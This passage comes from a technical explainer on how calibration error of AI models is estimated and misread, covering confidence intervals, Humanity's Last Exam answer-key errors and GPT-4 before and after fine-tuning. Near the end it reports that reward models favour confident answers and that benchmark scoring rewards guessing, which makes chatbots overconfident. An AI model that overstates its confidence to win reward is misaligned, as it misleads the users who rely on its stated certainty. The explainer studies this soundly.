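With 100 answers and 20 bins, the cutoff for $T$ is 0.014, which corresponds to an RMS error of about 12 points. The interval therefore includes zero for any model whose debiased estimate is below 12 points.

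The formula for $\sigma_0$ assumes that the model's confidences cover the whole range, because it adds up the noise from every bin, even empty ones. If all the answers had confidences of 80%, 90% or 95%, the right cutoff would be about 6 points instead of 12. The rule would then be too lenient, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct might have failed a stricter one. The simulations by Sun and colleagues don't rule this out. They included unevenly distributed confidences, and the intervals nearly always contained the true error at least as often as they should, but intervals that include zero too often would also pass that check.

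### Why the bootstrap fails for small errors

Researchers often get error bars from the bootstrap instead. They sample the original answers with replacement to make a new test of the same size, so some answers appear several times and others not at all. They recompute the error, repeat the process about a thousand times, and take the middle 90% of the results as the interval.

With 100 simulated answers, Sun and colleagues found that 90% bootstrap intervals contained the true error much less than 90% of the time when that error was small. With the pair estimator, this happens because a resampled test often contains two copies of the same answer, which the estimator treats as a pair. It then multiplies that answer's residual by itself, producing the kind of term it was designed to leave out. On average, the resampled estimates equal the ordinary squared gap, including its noise. For five answers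 with four right in the table above, they would average 0.01 instead of −0.03. This hardly matters when the true error is large, but when it is near zero, the whole interval can lie above it.

Intervals from two other resampling methods, subsampling and an adaptive version of HulC, contained the true error often enough but were much wider.

The choice of method changed the conclusion for a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease from brain scans and demographic data. The debiased estimate of its calibration error was 4.52%. The bootstrap interval ran from 2.97% to 11.30%, while Sun and colleagues' interval ran from 0% to 8.27%. They write that their method suggests the model is calibrated, but that goes too far because their interval also includes an error of 8%.

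### Ten thousand photographs

The same method gives much more informative intervals on CIFAR-10, which has 10,000 test photographs. Sun and colleagues used 50 bins and tested two networks, each without correction and then with each of four methods meant to improve calibration. Matrix scaling, like temperature scaling, adjusts the scores of a trained network, while focal loss and MMCE change how the network is trained.

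| Method | DenseNet-40: estimate | 90% interval | ResNet-110: estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.54% | 6.69% to 8.30% | 7.89% | 7.03% to 8.67% |
| Temperature scaling | 1.05% | 0% to 2.34% | 1.83% | above 0% to 2.86% |
| Matrix scaling | 1.23% | 0% to 2.36% | 2.04% | 0.62% to 3.00% |
| Focal loss | 1.19% | 0% to 2.15% | 1.13% | 0% to 2.37% |
| MMCE | 2.50% | 1.38% to 3.44% | 2.41% | 1.20% to 3.39% |

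The uncorrected networks are clearly miscalibrated, and every correction clearly helps. But the intervals for the four corrections overlap heavily, so even 10,000 photographs aren't enough to show which is best. The interval for the temperature-scaled ResNet reaches down to zero but excludes zero itself, because the estimate of 1.83% is above the cutoff of about 1.5% for a calibrated model on this test.

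### Training data in the test set

All of these intervals assume that the model has never trained on the test questions. Sun and colleagues tested the effect of breaking this assumption by replacing part of the CIFAR-10 test set with photographs from the ResNet's training set. The estimated error fell as they used more training photographs, and it was close to zero when they used only training photographs. A network that has memorized its training set classifies those photographs correctly with nearly 100% confidence, so it looks almost perfectly calibrated on them.

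The effect could be harder to spot in a language model. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to 100 answers. It has memorized half the questions and gets all 50 right, but gets only 40 of the 50 new ones right. Its accuracy is 90%, so the bin shows no error, even though the model is 10 points overconfident on new questions. MMLU has been public since 2020, before any of the four models in the Business Ethics test existed, so some of its questions may have been in their training data. Adding more questions from the same source would narrow the interval but wouldn't correct this error.

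### An interval that touches zero

Sun and colleagues would let a provider cite an interval that touches zero as evidence in a model's favour, but this standard is easy to meet on 100 questions. By a rough calculation that assumes evenly spread confidences, a model whose confidence is wrong by 10 points at every level would meet it about 60% of the time, and one wrong by 15 points would meet it about 30% of the time. The standard is even easier to meet on a smaller test, because the cutoff rises from 12 points to 24 with 25 questions and the same 20 bins.

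A test that finds no miscalibration is therefore evidence of calibration only if it was likely to detect miscalibration. The relevant figure for a safety argument is the upper end of the interval, which is the largest error reasonably consistent with the data. For the DenseNet with temperature scaling, that is 2.34%, which might be low enough to be useful. On a test like Business Ethics, even a debiased estimate of zero would have an interval reaching about 15 points if the confidences were evenly spread, or about 8 points if the answers fell into three bins as in the earlier example.

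The upper end also discourages small tests, because it rises as the number of questions falls. It applies to the RMS error, but a developer can also use it as a limit on the average gap, because the average gap is never larger than the RMS error.

### Related questions

The interval also assumes that the answers are independent. Many tests break this assumption, for example by including several questions about the same passage or repeating the same question. A model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several answers about it wrong, so five answers about one passage provide less information than five about unrelated passages.

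Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) adapts a standard correction to language-model tests, the clustered standard error, which measures the variation between groups of answers instead of between single answers. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing test results, the clustered standard error can be more than three times as large as the usual one. That paper describes the groups as repeated answers to one question, but the correction works for any group of related questions. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, a threefold increase means that 900 related answers give about the same precision as 100 independent ones.

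For groups of equal size, the effective number of answers is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (k-1)\rho},$$

where $k$ is the number of answers in a group and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. If 100 questions come in 20 groups of five and the correlation is 0.5, they are worth about 33 independent questions.

These formulas are for averages such as accuracy. For calibration, related questions also bias the debiased estimator. Two related answers tend to be right or wrong together, so the product of their residuals is positive on average even if the model is calibrated. For example, a bin might contain 20 answers with 80% confidence, in four groups of five with a correlation of 0.5 within each group. For a perfectly calibrated model, $T$ would average 0.017 in this bin, which corresponds to an RMS error of 13 points. A developer can restore the correction by using only pairs from different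 groups, but the spread formulas would still need adjusting.

### How many labels any method needs

A better estimator can remove bias, but it can't supply information that the test doesn't contain. Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, claims to have found the limit for the ordinary, unsquared calibration error. If a model's error rate is $\varepsilon$ and a developer has $n$ labelled answers, Wang argues that the uncertainty of even the best estimator is proportional to

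$$\left(\frac{L\varepsilon}{n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

$L$ limits how steeply the gap between accuracy and confidence can change as confidence changes.

The formula comes from balancing the two biases of binning. With $M$ bins of equal width, the gap can change by at most $L/M$ within a bin, so cancelling can't hide more than that. Each bin holds about $n/M$ answers. When the model is usually right, the variance of one answer is roughly $\varepsilon$, so the noise in a bin is about $\sqrt{\varepsilon M/n}$. The two amounts are equal when

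$$M = \left(\frac{L^2 n}{\varepsilon}\right)^{1/3},$$

and each is then $(L\varepsilon/n)^{1/3}$. Futami and Fujisawa's bound has the same cube root. Wang adds the error rate and an argument that no other estimator can improve on the cube root by more than a logarithmic factor.

Wang concludes that better models are harder to audit. Rarer errors reduce the noise, but they also reduce the size of the miscalibration that matters. A model that is 98% accurate can't be overconfident by more than 2 points on average, so a measurement accurate to within 3 points is useless. Measuring the calibration error to within half the error rate $\varepsilon$ takes about $8L/\varepsilon^2$ labels. With $L = 1$, that is about 310 labels for an error rate of 16% and 20,000 for 2%.

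Wang calls the value of the formula for a given test its verification floor, and treats smaller differences in calibration as noise. The preprint gives these floors for $L = 1$:

| Test | Questions | Error rate | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of MMLU | 14,042 | 15% | 2.2 points |
| One MMLU subject | 250 | 15% | 8.4 points |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 198 | 50% | 13.6 points |

For the 100 Business Ethics questions, an error rate of 20% would give a floor of 12.6 points.

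### Worst cases and unknown constants

*The Verification Tax* is a preprint by a single author, Wang, and several of its numbers are wrong. For all of MMLU with an error rate of 16% and $L = 1.4$, Wang gives a floor of 0.028, but the formula gives 0.025, the value in the preprint's appendix. Wang also says calibration on MMLU is 4.7 times harder to verify than accuracy, but with the corrected floor the ratio is about 4.1.

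The errors in the floors for single MMLU subjects are more serious. The appendix gives a floor of 0.175 for Professional Law, which has 1,534 questions. The formula produces that value only if $n$ is 57, the number of subjects in MMLU. With $n$ = 1,534, the floor is 0.058. Wang also compares these calibration floors with differences in accuracy. The best and worst of three models differed by 4 points on Professional Law, which Wang classes as noise, but Wang's formula for accuracy gives a floor of only 2.4 points. The claim that 65% of the subject rankings are noise depends on these comparisons, so it has little support.

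Even the correctly calculated floors don't measure the uncertainty, because the proofs establish only how it grows or shrinks with $L$, $\varepsilon$ and $n$. The formula is multiplied by an unknown constant, which Wang sets to one, so the true limit could be several times higher or lower. $L$ is also uncertain. For one Qwen model on MMLU, Wang estimates it as 2.45 in one table and 5.00, the highest value the method allows, in another.

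The floors are also for the worst case, a model whose accuracy moves above and below its confidence as sharply as $L$ permits. The models Wang tested are much simpler. Llama-3.1-405B had a mean confidence of 96% on MMLU and an accuracy of 84%. Its ECE was 11.8 points, almost the same as the 12-point difference between them, so it must be overconfident at nearly every level. Overconfidence and underconfidence therefore cancel very little, and the developer can estimate the error almost as easily as an ordinary average. Wang's bootstrap interval runs from 11.3 to 12.4 points, about half a point either side of the estimate, compared with a floor of 2.5 points. The bootstrap is probably adequate here because the error is large.

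The limit doesn't apply to the RMS error either. For a miscalibrated model, Sun and colleagues' interval shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, faster than with the cube root. A developer can use Wang's formula as a warning that small tests measure calibration imprecisely, but should get the uncertainty of an actual figure from an interval or a simulation based on the model's confidences.

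### Choosing which answers to label

Wang also argues that a developer can learn more from the same number of labels by choosing which answers to label. The developer first runs the model on many unlabelled cases and records its confidences. The developer then labels answers at regularly spaced confidence levels, using half of the labels, to find where the model is overconfident and where underconfident. The other half go to levels where the direction of the error is clear. Once the direction is known, chance variation can cancel out, as it does in V-ECE.

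According to Wang, the uncertainty then falls to about $\sqrt{\varepsilon/n}$, regardless of $L$. With an error rate of 5% and $L = 1$, measuring calibration to within 2 points would take about 125 chosen labels instead of 6,250 random ones, again with the unknown constants set to one.

The proof has a gap, however. $L$ limits the slope of the difference between accuracy and confidence, but this doesn't force the difference to grow, so it can stay near zero over a wider range of confidences than the proof assumes. For well-calibrated models, where developers most want to prove a small error, the difference is near zero everywhere, so the first round of labels may not show a clear direction at any level.

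Wang's experiment is better evidence that choosing which questions to label helps. Using MMLU questions with known answers, Wang estimated the calibration of three models from 2,000 chosen labels. The estimates were off by 0.8 to 0.9 points, and adding chosen labels reduced the error faster than adding random ones. But all three models were overconfident by more than 11 points, which made it easy to tell overconfidence from underconfidence.

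Choosing which answers to label can help a safety argument in a simpler way. If the hospital accepts only answers with more than 90% confidence, the developer can spend the whole labelling budget on those answers. With a random sample, the developer would use many of the labels on answers that go to a doctor anyway.

### Testing without labels

Wang's strongest claim is that nobody can measure calibration without labels, no matter how many answers the model gives or how capable the second model that judges them is. Suppose a model attaches 90% confidence to every answer. Its calibration error is 0 if 90% of the answers are right and 0.9 if they are all wrong, but its answers and confidences are identical in both cases. A method that uses only these must give the same estimate in both cases, so it is off by at least 0.45 in one of them.

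This is correct, but it assumes that the developer knows nothing about which world is more likely. An assumption can replace some labels. For example, one recalibration method assumes that a chatbot's base model is already calibrated. The result is only as reliable as that assumption, and testing the assumption requires labels.

Wang also claims that a model's own signals contain no information about its calibration error. The proof doesn't show this, because a signal can fail in the worst case and still be informative in most realistic ones. Wang's evidence is that most of the tested combinations of model and benchmark had no significant correlation between confidence and the size of the calibration gap. Judging by their p-values, some of these correlations used only three bins. A correlation over three points is almost never significant, so the lack of significance in those cases is weak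 evidence that confidence and the gap are unrelated, just as results from 100 questions are weak evidence that a model is calibrated.

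## Humanity's Last Exam and the effect of wrong answer keys

Confidence intervals and debiased estimators allow for chance, but they assume that the answer key is right. If the key is wrong, a correct answer counts as a mistake. Humanity's Last Exam is a useful case because its developers publish a calibration error for every model they test, and other researchers have since checked its questions for mistakes.

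Nearly 1,000 specialists wrote the benchmark's 2,500 questions, which cover more than a hundred subjects. About a quarter are multiple choice, and the rest require a short exact answer. The model is prompted for an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. Another language model, o3-mini, then compares the answer with the key and extracts the confidence.

If a response contains no confidence, the judge is instructed to enter 100%. This rule can greatly increase the measured calibration error. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is right on 10% of the questions and gives every answer 10% confidence. If it leaves out its confidence on 100 of the 2,500 questions, those answers count as 100% confident and 10% accurate, and the RMS calibration error rises from 0 to 18 points.

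Phan and colleagues report these results for eight models from 2024 and early 2025:

| Model | RMS calibration error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89% | 2.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88% | 4.6% |
| Grok 2 | 87% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84% | 4.1% |
| o1 | 83% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 82% | 6.6% |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | 80% | 13.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | 73% | 8.5% |

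When accuracy is this close to zero, the calibration error mostly measures how high the stated confidences are.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the text questions in February 2026 and found calibration errors ranging from 40% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 73% for Grok 4.1 Fast. On the same questions, GPT-4o had an accuracy of 2.3% and a calibration error of 88%, while Claude Opus 4.6 had an accuracy of 39%. If GPT-4o's accuracy had risen to 39% and its confidences had stayed the same, its calibration error would have fallen by roughly 37 points. Higher accuracy could therefore explain most of the 48-point difference between the two models' calibration errors, with a modest drop in confidence explaining the rest.

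### Bins that hold a fixed number of answers

The benchmark's calibration code sorts the answers by confidence and divides them into bins of equal size. Phan and colleagues don't give the bin size in their paper. Zhai and colleagues, who follow the official code, set what they call a smoothing parameter to 100. This is most likely the number of answers in a bin, which would make 25 bins for the full test.

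For bins of $n_m$ answers with accuracy $p$, the noise floor of the RMS error is about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n_m}$. The floor for ordinary ECE is about 0.8 times this. With $p = 0.3$, the RMS floor is 4.6 points for bins of 100 and 7.2 points for bins of 40.

The total number of questions doesn't appear in the formula. A test with 250,000 questions would still have a floor of 4.6 points, because each of its 2,500 bins of 100 would be as noisy as before. Extra questions make the measured figure vary less from test to test, but they lower the floor only if the developer also uses bigger bins.

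Because the noise adds to the squared error, a developer can subtract the square of the floor from the square of the measured error and take the root. For $p = 0.3$, this gives:

| Measured error | Corrected, bins of 100 | Corrected, bins of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 49.8 points | 49.5 points |
| 8 points | 6.6 points | 3.4 points |

Noise is therefore irrelevant to the errors researchers have reported so far on Humanity's Last Exam, whatever the exact bin size, though it would matter for a model with an error of 8 points.

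It would matter more on a smaller benchmark such as *TCSAlgBench*, whose 398 problems fill only about four bins of 100 or ten bins of 40. With four bins, overconfidence and underconfidence can easily cancel within a bin. With ten bins and $p = 0.3$, a perfectly calibrated model would usually have a measured error between about 5 and 9 points, so an error of 8 would be no evidence of miscalibration. On 2,500 questions with bins of 100, the usual range would be about 4 to 5 points, and an error of 8 would be clear evidence of miscalibration.

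### Checking the answer key

Mistakes in the answer key were likely from the start, because Phan and colleagues did not expect reviewers to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. After publication, they offered rewards for reported errors and hired students to solve a sample of the questions in full. They also had experts review two samples of 200 questions, and fixed or removed faulty questions after the first round. They estimate from this that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers. With a sample of 200, this estimate could easily be 5 percentage points too high or too low.

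The rate also depends on how reviewers settle disputes. In biology, chemistry and health, it was about 18% when several experts reviewed each question and its author could reply. It would have been 25% if one expert's dissent had been enough to count against a question.

Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba checked the whole benchmark in two stages. Outside specialists judged each question, its answer and its worked solution separately. Several language models also attempted each question repeatedly, and in-house specialists weighed both kinds of evidence. They accepted 668 questions without changes.

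In the second stage, two independent teams proposed repairs for questions they could fix without changing what the question tested. Language models generated other repairs, and specialists made the final choice. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remain uncertain, for example because the specialists disagreed or nobody on the teams had the necessary expertise.

They then tested eight models before and after the corrections, and their results table covers seven. The revised subset below contains only questions whose problem or answer they had changed, since correcting the worked solution can't affect a score.

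| Model | Full set: accuracy | Full set: calibration error | Revised subset: accuracy | Revised subset: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% → 48% | 56% → 49% | 19% → 49% | 74% → 45% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% → 43% | 45% → 36% | 14% → 52% | 63% → 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% → 39% | 55% → 46% | 14% → 48% | 70% → 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% → 47% | 40% → 32% | 20% → 50% | 59% → 27% |
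| Grok 4.1 Fast | 20% → 29% | 73% → 63% | 8% → 43% | 83% → 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% → 36% | 56% → 46% | 8% → 47% | 70% → 28% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30% → 38% | 66% → 57% | 14% → 48% | 79% → 44% |

The paper's text and table disagree by up to about a point on several accuracy gains. Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max also have identical accuracies before correction on both sets, which may be a copying error. Neither problem is large enough to change the pattern.

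In every row, the calibration error falls by about as much as accuracy rises. For Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy on the full set rose by 8 points and the error fell by 7. On the revised subset, accuracy rose by 30 points and the error fell by 29. The models' average confidence on the full set hardly changed, so nearly all of the improvement came from marking the answers differently.

The table also allows a rough estimate of the share of questions that were revised. If scores on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the gain on the full set should equal the gain on the revised subset multiplied by that subset's share of the test. For most of the models, this puts the share at about 26%. This isn't an estimate of the share of wrong keys, because some revisions only repaired notation or clarified the wording.

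Wrong answer keys explain only part of the measured overconfidence. Even after correction, the calibration errors on the full set ranged from 32% to 63%, far above the noise floor. Some of the 689 uncertain questions probably still have wrong keys, but most of them would need to have wrong keys to explain errors that large.

### Whether the corrections favour the models

The corrections may have made the models look better than they are. Zhai and colleagues used language models to flag suspicious questions and suggest repairs. Specialists were more likely to recheck a key if several strong models confidently gave a different answer. A wrong key that matched the models' own mistake would have attracted less attention. Corrections found this way tend to change answers from marked wrong to marked right, which raises accuracy and lowers the calibration error even if the specialists judge every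 case correctly.

Some corrections are also open to argument. One question was about the expected acceptance rate in speculative decoding when the same model serves as both the draft model, which proposes tokens, and the target model, which accepts or rejects them. The original key was "less than 1", because rounding differences on real hardware make the draft and target probabilities slightly unequal. The new key is exactly 1, which is correct for the algorithm in theory. With the new key, a model that answered 1 with 95% confidence is counted as right rather than overconfident, even though two competent people could mark the question differently.

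A developer can reduce this bias by checking a random sample of questions, whether or not the model agreed with the key, and by hiding the model's answers from the checkers.

### Why a wrong key looks like overconfidence

Suppose a share $\eta$ of the keys is wrong, and a model's mistakes never happen to match a wrong key. If the model is really right with probability $a$, its measured accuracy is

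$$a(1-\eta).$$

If 10% of the answer keys are wrong, a calibrated model with 90% confidence has a measured accuracy of 81%, so it looks overconfident by 9 points. At 50% confidence, its measured accuracy is 45% and the false gap is 5 points. The gap grows with confidence because more of the confident answers are right, and wrong keys lower measured accuracy only by marking right answers as wrong.

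The model isn't shown the answer key, so it can't lower its confidence to allow for a wrong one. It is shown the question, and faults there apparently do lower its confidence a little. When Zhai and colleagues repaired faulty problem statements, the models' average confidence on those questions rose by about 2 to 11 points.

Adding questions from the same source doesn't remove the false gap. With 1,000 answers at 90% confidence, the measured accuracy would be 81%, give or take about 1.2 points, and with 100,000 the margin would shrink to about 0.1 points. The larger test would make the developer more certain that the model is overconfident, even though it is calibrated. Sun and colleagues' interval would have the same problem, since it is also calculated from the marked answers.

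As models improve, wrong keys will therefore limit what the benchmark can measure. If 15% of its keys were wrong, a calibrated model with 95% confidence in every answer would have a measured error of about 14 points, compared with a noise floor of at most 5 points for bins of 100.

Wrong keys can hide miscalibration too. If a model is right 90% of the time but gives 80% confidence, about 11% wrong keys would lower its measured accuracy to 80%, and it would look calibrated. It is more dangerous when a model has learned the same error as the person who wrote the key, because its wrong answers count as right and its overconfidence is concealed. If the hospital's test questions contained an outdated treatment that the model had also learned, the test would make the model look safer than it is.

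If the developer knew $\eta$, they could recover the true accuracy by dividing the measured accuracy by $1-\eta$, for example 81% / 0.9 = 90%. But wrong keys may be more common in some subjects or at some confidence levels than others, so the developer would need to estimate $\eta$ for each bin. Checking a few dozen answers in the bin that matters, such as those the hospital would accept without a doctor, is probably more useful than adding thousands of unchecked questions.

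Tests without an answer key have a similar problem if the judge makes mistakes. The problems in *TCSAlgBench* ask for proofs, and a proof counts as correct if at least two of three GPT-5.5 judges accept it. When Claude Opus 4.8 judged one system's proofs instead, the number of solved problems fell from 84 to 72. One of the researchers checked ten accepted proofs and found them all correct. But if a fifth of the accepted proofs were wrong, a sample of ten would still contain none of them about 11% of the time. The check also didn't cover rejected proofs, so it doesn't show how often the judges reject correct ones.

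### Questions kept because models failed them

Phan and colleagues tried every proposed question on several leading models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1. They accepted an exact-answer question only if all the models failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one model got it right. They say the low accuracies are therefore partly by design. The calibration errors are also partly by design.

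About 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts to submit a question passed this filter, or roughly 19%. A model that gave 81% confidence to every question, and answered all of the rejected ones correctly but none of the others, would be perfectly calibrated on the attempted questions. On the questions that passed, its accuracy would be 0% and its calibration error would be 81 points, which is in the middle of the range that Phan and colleagues report. The real models were surely less accurate on the rejected questions, because one correct answer from any model was usually enough for a rejection. The example shows only that an error of 81 points on filtered questions doesn't prove that a model is overconfident on unfiltered ones.

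The filter has a weaker effect on models that were not used in it. Suppose a newer model is right on 90% of all submissions and always gives 90% confidence, but is right on only 60% of the questions that older models failed. On those questions, it would look overconfident by 30 points. If it could recognize the harder questions, it would lower its confidence on them, and the gap would shrink. The measured error therefore combines the effect of selecting questions with a real failure to recognize difficulty. To separate the two, a developer would need the model's confidences on a random sample of the original submissions, including the rejected ones.

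The filter also raises the share of wrong keys. If a question is easy but its key is wrong, every model that answers correctly is marked wrong, and the question passes the filter. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key and all of those passed, they would make up about 16% of the 13,000 questions sent to human reviewers.

The results after correction fit this explanation. All seven models in the table had higher accuracy on the revised subset than on the full corrected test, although the difference for Gemini 3 Pro was less than one percentage point. DeepSeek-V3.2 got 47% of the revised questions right, compared with 36% overall. Some of these questions had probably passed the filter because of a mistake rather than their difficulty. But corrections that favoured the models' answers would produce the same pattern, so this is weak evidence on its own.

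### Calibration error and hallucination

Phan and colleagues interpret the high calibration errors as a sign of hallucination, in which models confidently make up answers instead of recognizing that they can't answer the question. This is reasonable for a model that states 90% confidence and is almost always wrong, but calibration error doesn't measure how often a model hallucinates. A model that made up a wrong answer to every question would have a calibration error of zero if it gave each answer 0% confidence, and a model that answered every question correctly with the same stated confidence would have an error of 100%.

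*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why a model can have low calibration error and still hallucinate often. The paper defines a hallucination as a plausible falsehood and studies models that have just finished pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It proves that a calibrated model must make errors on facts with no pattern to learn, such as birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Their result concerns the probability a model assigns to a piece of text rather than its verbalized confidence, so it doesn't apply directly to the figures from Humanity's Last Exam.

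They also object to how most benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, score answers. A correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, so a model maximizes its score by always guessing. The separate calibration error doesn't change this incentive, because it doesn't affect the accuracy score.

Their alternative is to put a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

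$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points, and the model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. Evaluators can then compare accuracy and error rates at different thresholds without asking for a numerical confidence. For the hospital, this would be a more direct test than an average calibration error, because it measures whether the model holds back when it should.

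This kind of marking is even more sensitive to wrong keys. Suppose a model answers every question correctly, but 10% of the keys are wrong. At the 90% threshold, it gains 0.9 points per question from the correct keys and loses 0.9 from the wrong ones, so it averages zero, the same as a model that always answers "I don't know". If 15% of the keys are wrong, it averages −0.5. With the same 15% wrong, it would average 0.7 at a threshold of 50%, where a wrong answer loses only 1 point.

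## GPT-4 before and after preference fine-tuning

A calibration figure can go out of date, because developers often keep training a model after testing it. A chatbot begins as a base model, which has only learned to predict text. Its developer then trains it to follow instructions and give answers people want. This post-training usually includes preference fine-tuning, which makes highly rated answers more likely. The ratings come from people or a reward model, a separate model that predicts people's preferences.

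OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known comparison of the two stages, with reliability diagrams for the base and post-trained models on the same subset of MMLU. OpenAI calls the base model "highly calibrated" and writes that post-training "hurts calibration significantly". The calibration errors usually quoted from the diagrams are 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after. OpenAI does not report error bars or the number of questions in the subset.

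Post-training doesn't seem to have made GPT-4 less knowledgeable. The versions before and after post-training did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exams OpenAI tried, so calibration probably changed because the model's confidences changed, not because its answers got worse.

### Four confidences for every question

OpenAI binned the model's confidence in each of the four options, A to D, so every question contributes four data points. Many researchers bin only the confidence in the answer the model chooses, which usually gives a larger calibration error.

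Suppose a model puts 97% on one option and 1% on each of the other three, but its top option is right only 80% of the time. The model is then overconfident in its top option by 17 points. The other three options are right 20% of the time between them, or 6.7% each, so the model is underconfident in each by 5.7 points. The average gap over all four options is 8.5 points, half the gap for the top option. This is because the four confidences add up to 100% and exactly one option is right, so the overconfidence in the top option equals the total underconfidence in the other three.

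If GPT-4 was overconfident in this simple way, a calibration error of 0.074 over all options corresponds to about 0.15 for chosen answers. But a model can't be overconfident by more than its error rate, and GPT-4's error rate on the whole of MMLU was slightly lower, at 0.136. So either the subset was harder than average or the calibration errors followed a more complicated pattern. The hospital acts on chosen answers, so the calibration error relevant to it was probably still larger than 0.074.

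### Which of the two errors chance could explain

The noise floor depends on the missing sample size, but it is possible to work it out for a range of sizes. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 97% to one option and 1% to each of the others on three quarters of the questions, and 55%, 25%, 15% and 5% on the rest. Its accuracy would be about 86.5%, almost the same as GPT-4's on MMLU. With ten equal-width bins, its average measured error would be:

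| Questions | Noise floor |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.9 points |
| 200 | 1.4 points |
| 1,000 | 0.6 points |
| 5,000 | 0.3 points |
| 14,042 (all of MMLU) | 0.2 points |

On about 800 questions, a perfectly calibrated model would be expected to show an error of 0.7 points from sampling noise alone. The error quoted for the base model is the same size, so the base model could have been perfectly calibrated. The figure is good evidence that the model was close to calibrated, but it only weakly constrains how close.

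Chance can't explain the error of 0.074 after fine-tuning, because a calibrated model would average that much error only on a test of fewer than ten questions. The increase of about 7 percentage points is real, but the tenfold ratio between the two errors is unreliable because the smaller one may be entirely noise.

### Accurate probabilities and rewarded answers

When a model learns to predict text, its penalty at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose one of two answers is right 80% of the time, and the model gives it probability $q$. The average penalty is

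$$-0.8 \ln q - 0.2 \ln(1-q),$$

which is lowest when $q$ is 0.8. Being too sure costs the model as surely as being too doubtful.

Suppose the model picks an answer according to its probabilities and gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its average reward is $0.8q + 0.2(1-q)$, which rises until $q$ reaches 1.

| Probability of the likelier answer | Average penalty in text prediction | Average reward for right answers |
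|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 94% | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 0.93 | 0.79 |

A model that maximizes this reward will sharpen its probabilities, which means making the likely answers likelier still. A language model computes a score for each option, called a logit, and the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the odds between the options. A probability of 0.80 means odds of 4 to 1. Doubling the logits squares the odds to 16 to 1, which is a probability of 0.94. If the model was calibrated before, doubling its logits has these effects:

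| Confidence before (and accuracy) | Confidence after | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| 60% | 69% | 9 points |
| 70% | 84% | 14 points |
| 80% | 94% | 14 points |
| 90% | 99% | 9 points |
| 99% | 99.99% | 1 point |

Doubling the logits doesn't change which answer is likelier, so accuracy stays the same if the model always gives its most likely answer. Temperature scaling with a temperature of 2 halves the logits and restores the original probabilities. Real post-training rarely changes the logits this uniformly.

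Developers usually limit the sharpening by penalizing a model for moving far from its starting point. With the standard form of this penalty, the best strategy is to multiply each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and then rescale the results to add up to 1. If the more likely answer's reward is $1.39\beta$ higher than the other's, its odds quadruple, and 80% again becomes 94%. Whether this harms calibration depends on the reward. A reward model that gives higher scores to correct answers would raise accuracy along with confidence, while one that gives higher scores for style would raise confidence alone.

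Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, describe two ways that training on rewards can harm calibration. Leng and colleagues (2025) found that reward models often score confident responses higher whether or not they are correct, so training on those scores makes a chatbot overconfident. Xiao and colleagues (2025) attribute the problem to preference collapse, in which a model concentrates its probability on the preferred answer and leaves little for alternatives that might be right.

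### A theory that predicts which models are calibrated

The penalty for wrong token probabilities explains why a base model might be calibrated on a choice between A, B, C and D, where one token is the whole answer. It doesn't explain calibration on open questions, where "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory for this case. It samples many responses, groups them by meaning and defines confidence as the share in the largest group.

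Suppose a model assigns 70% confidence to a set of answers but is right on only 60% of them. It could lower its average penalty by making all the wordings of its most probable answer slightly less likely. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this type would help. They assume that pre-training finds any such improvement that is easy to learn. To make the adjustment, the model must be able to estimate, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to give that answer. They have proved only weaker statements for this part of the theory.

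The theory makes three predictions. Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. Preference fine-tuning and other reinforcement learning can break calibration, because they don't use the text-prediction penalty. Step-by-step reasoning can break it even in a base model, because a model often can't predict its answer until it has worked through the problem.

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of maths problems and two of factual questions. They sampled 50 responses to each question. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and small models did about as well as large ones. Many of the post-trained models were overconfident. On the maths problems, base models that reasoned step by step were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right but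 often made up only a modest share of the samples.

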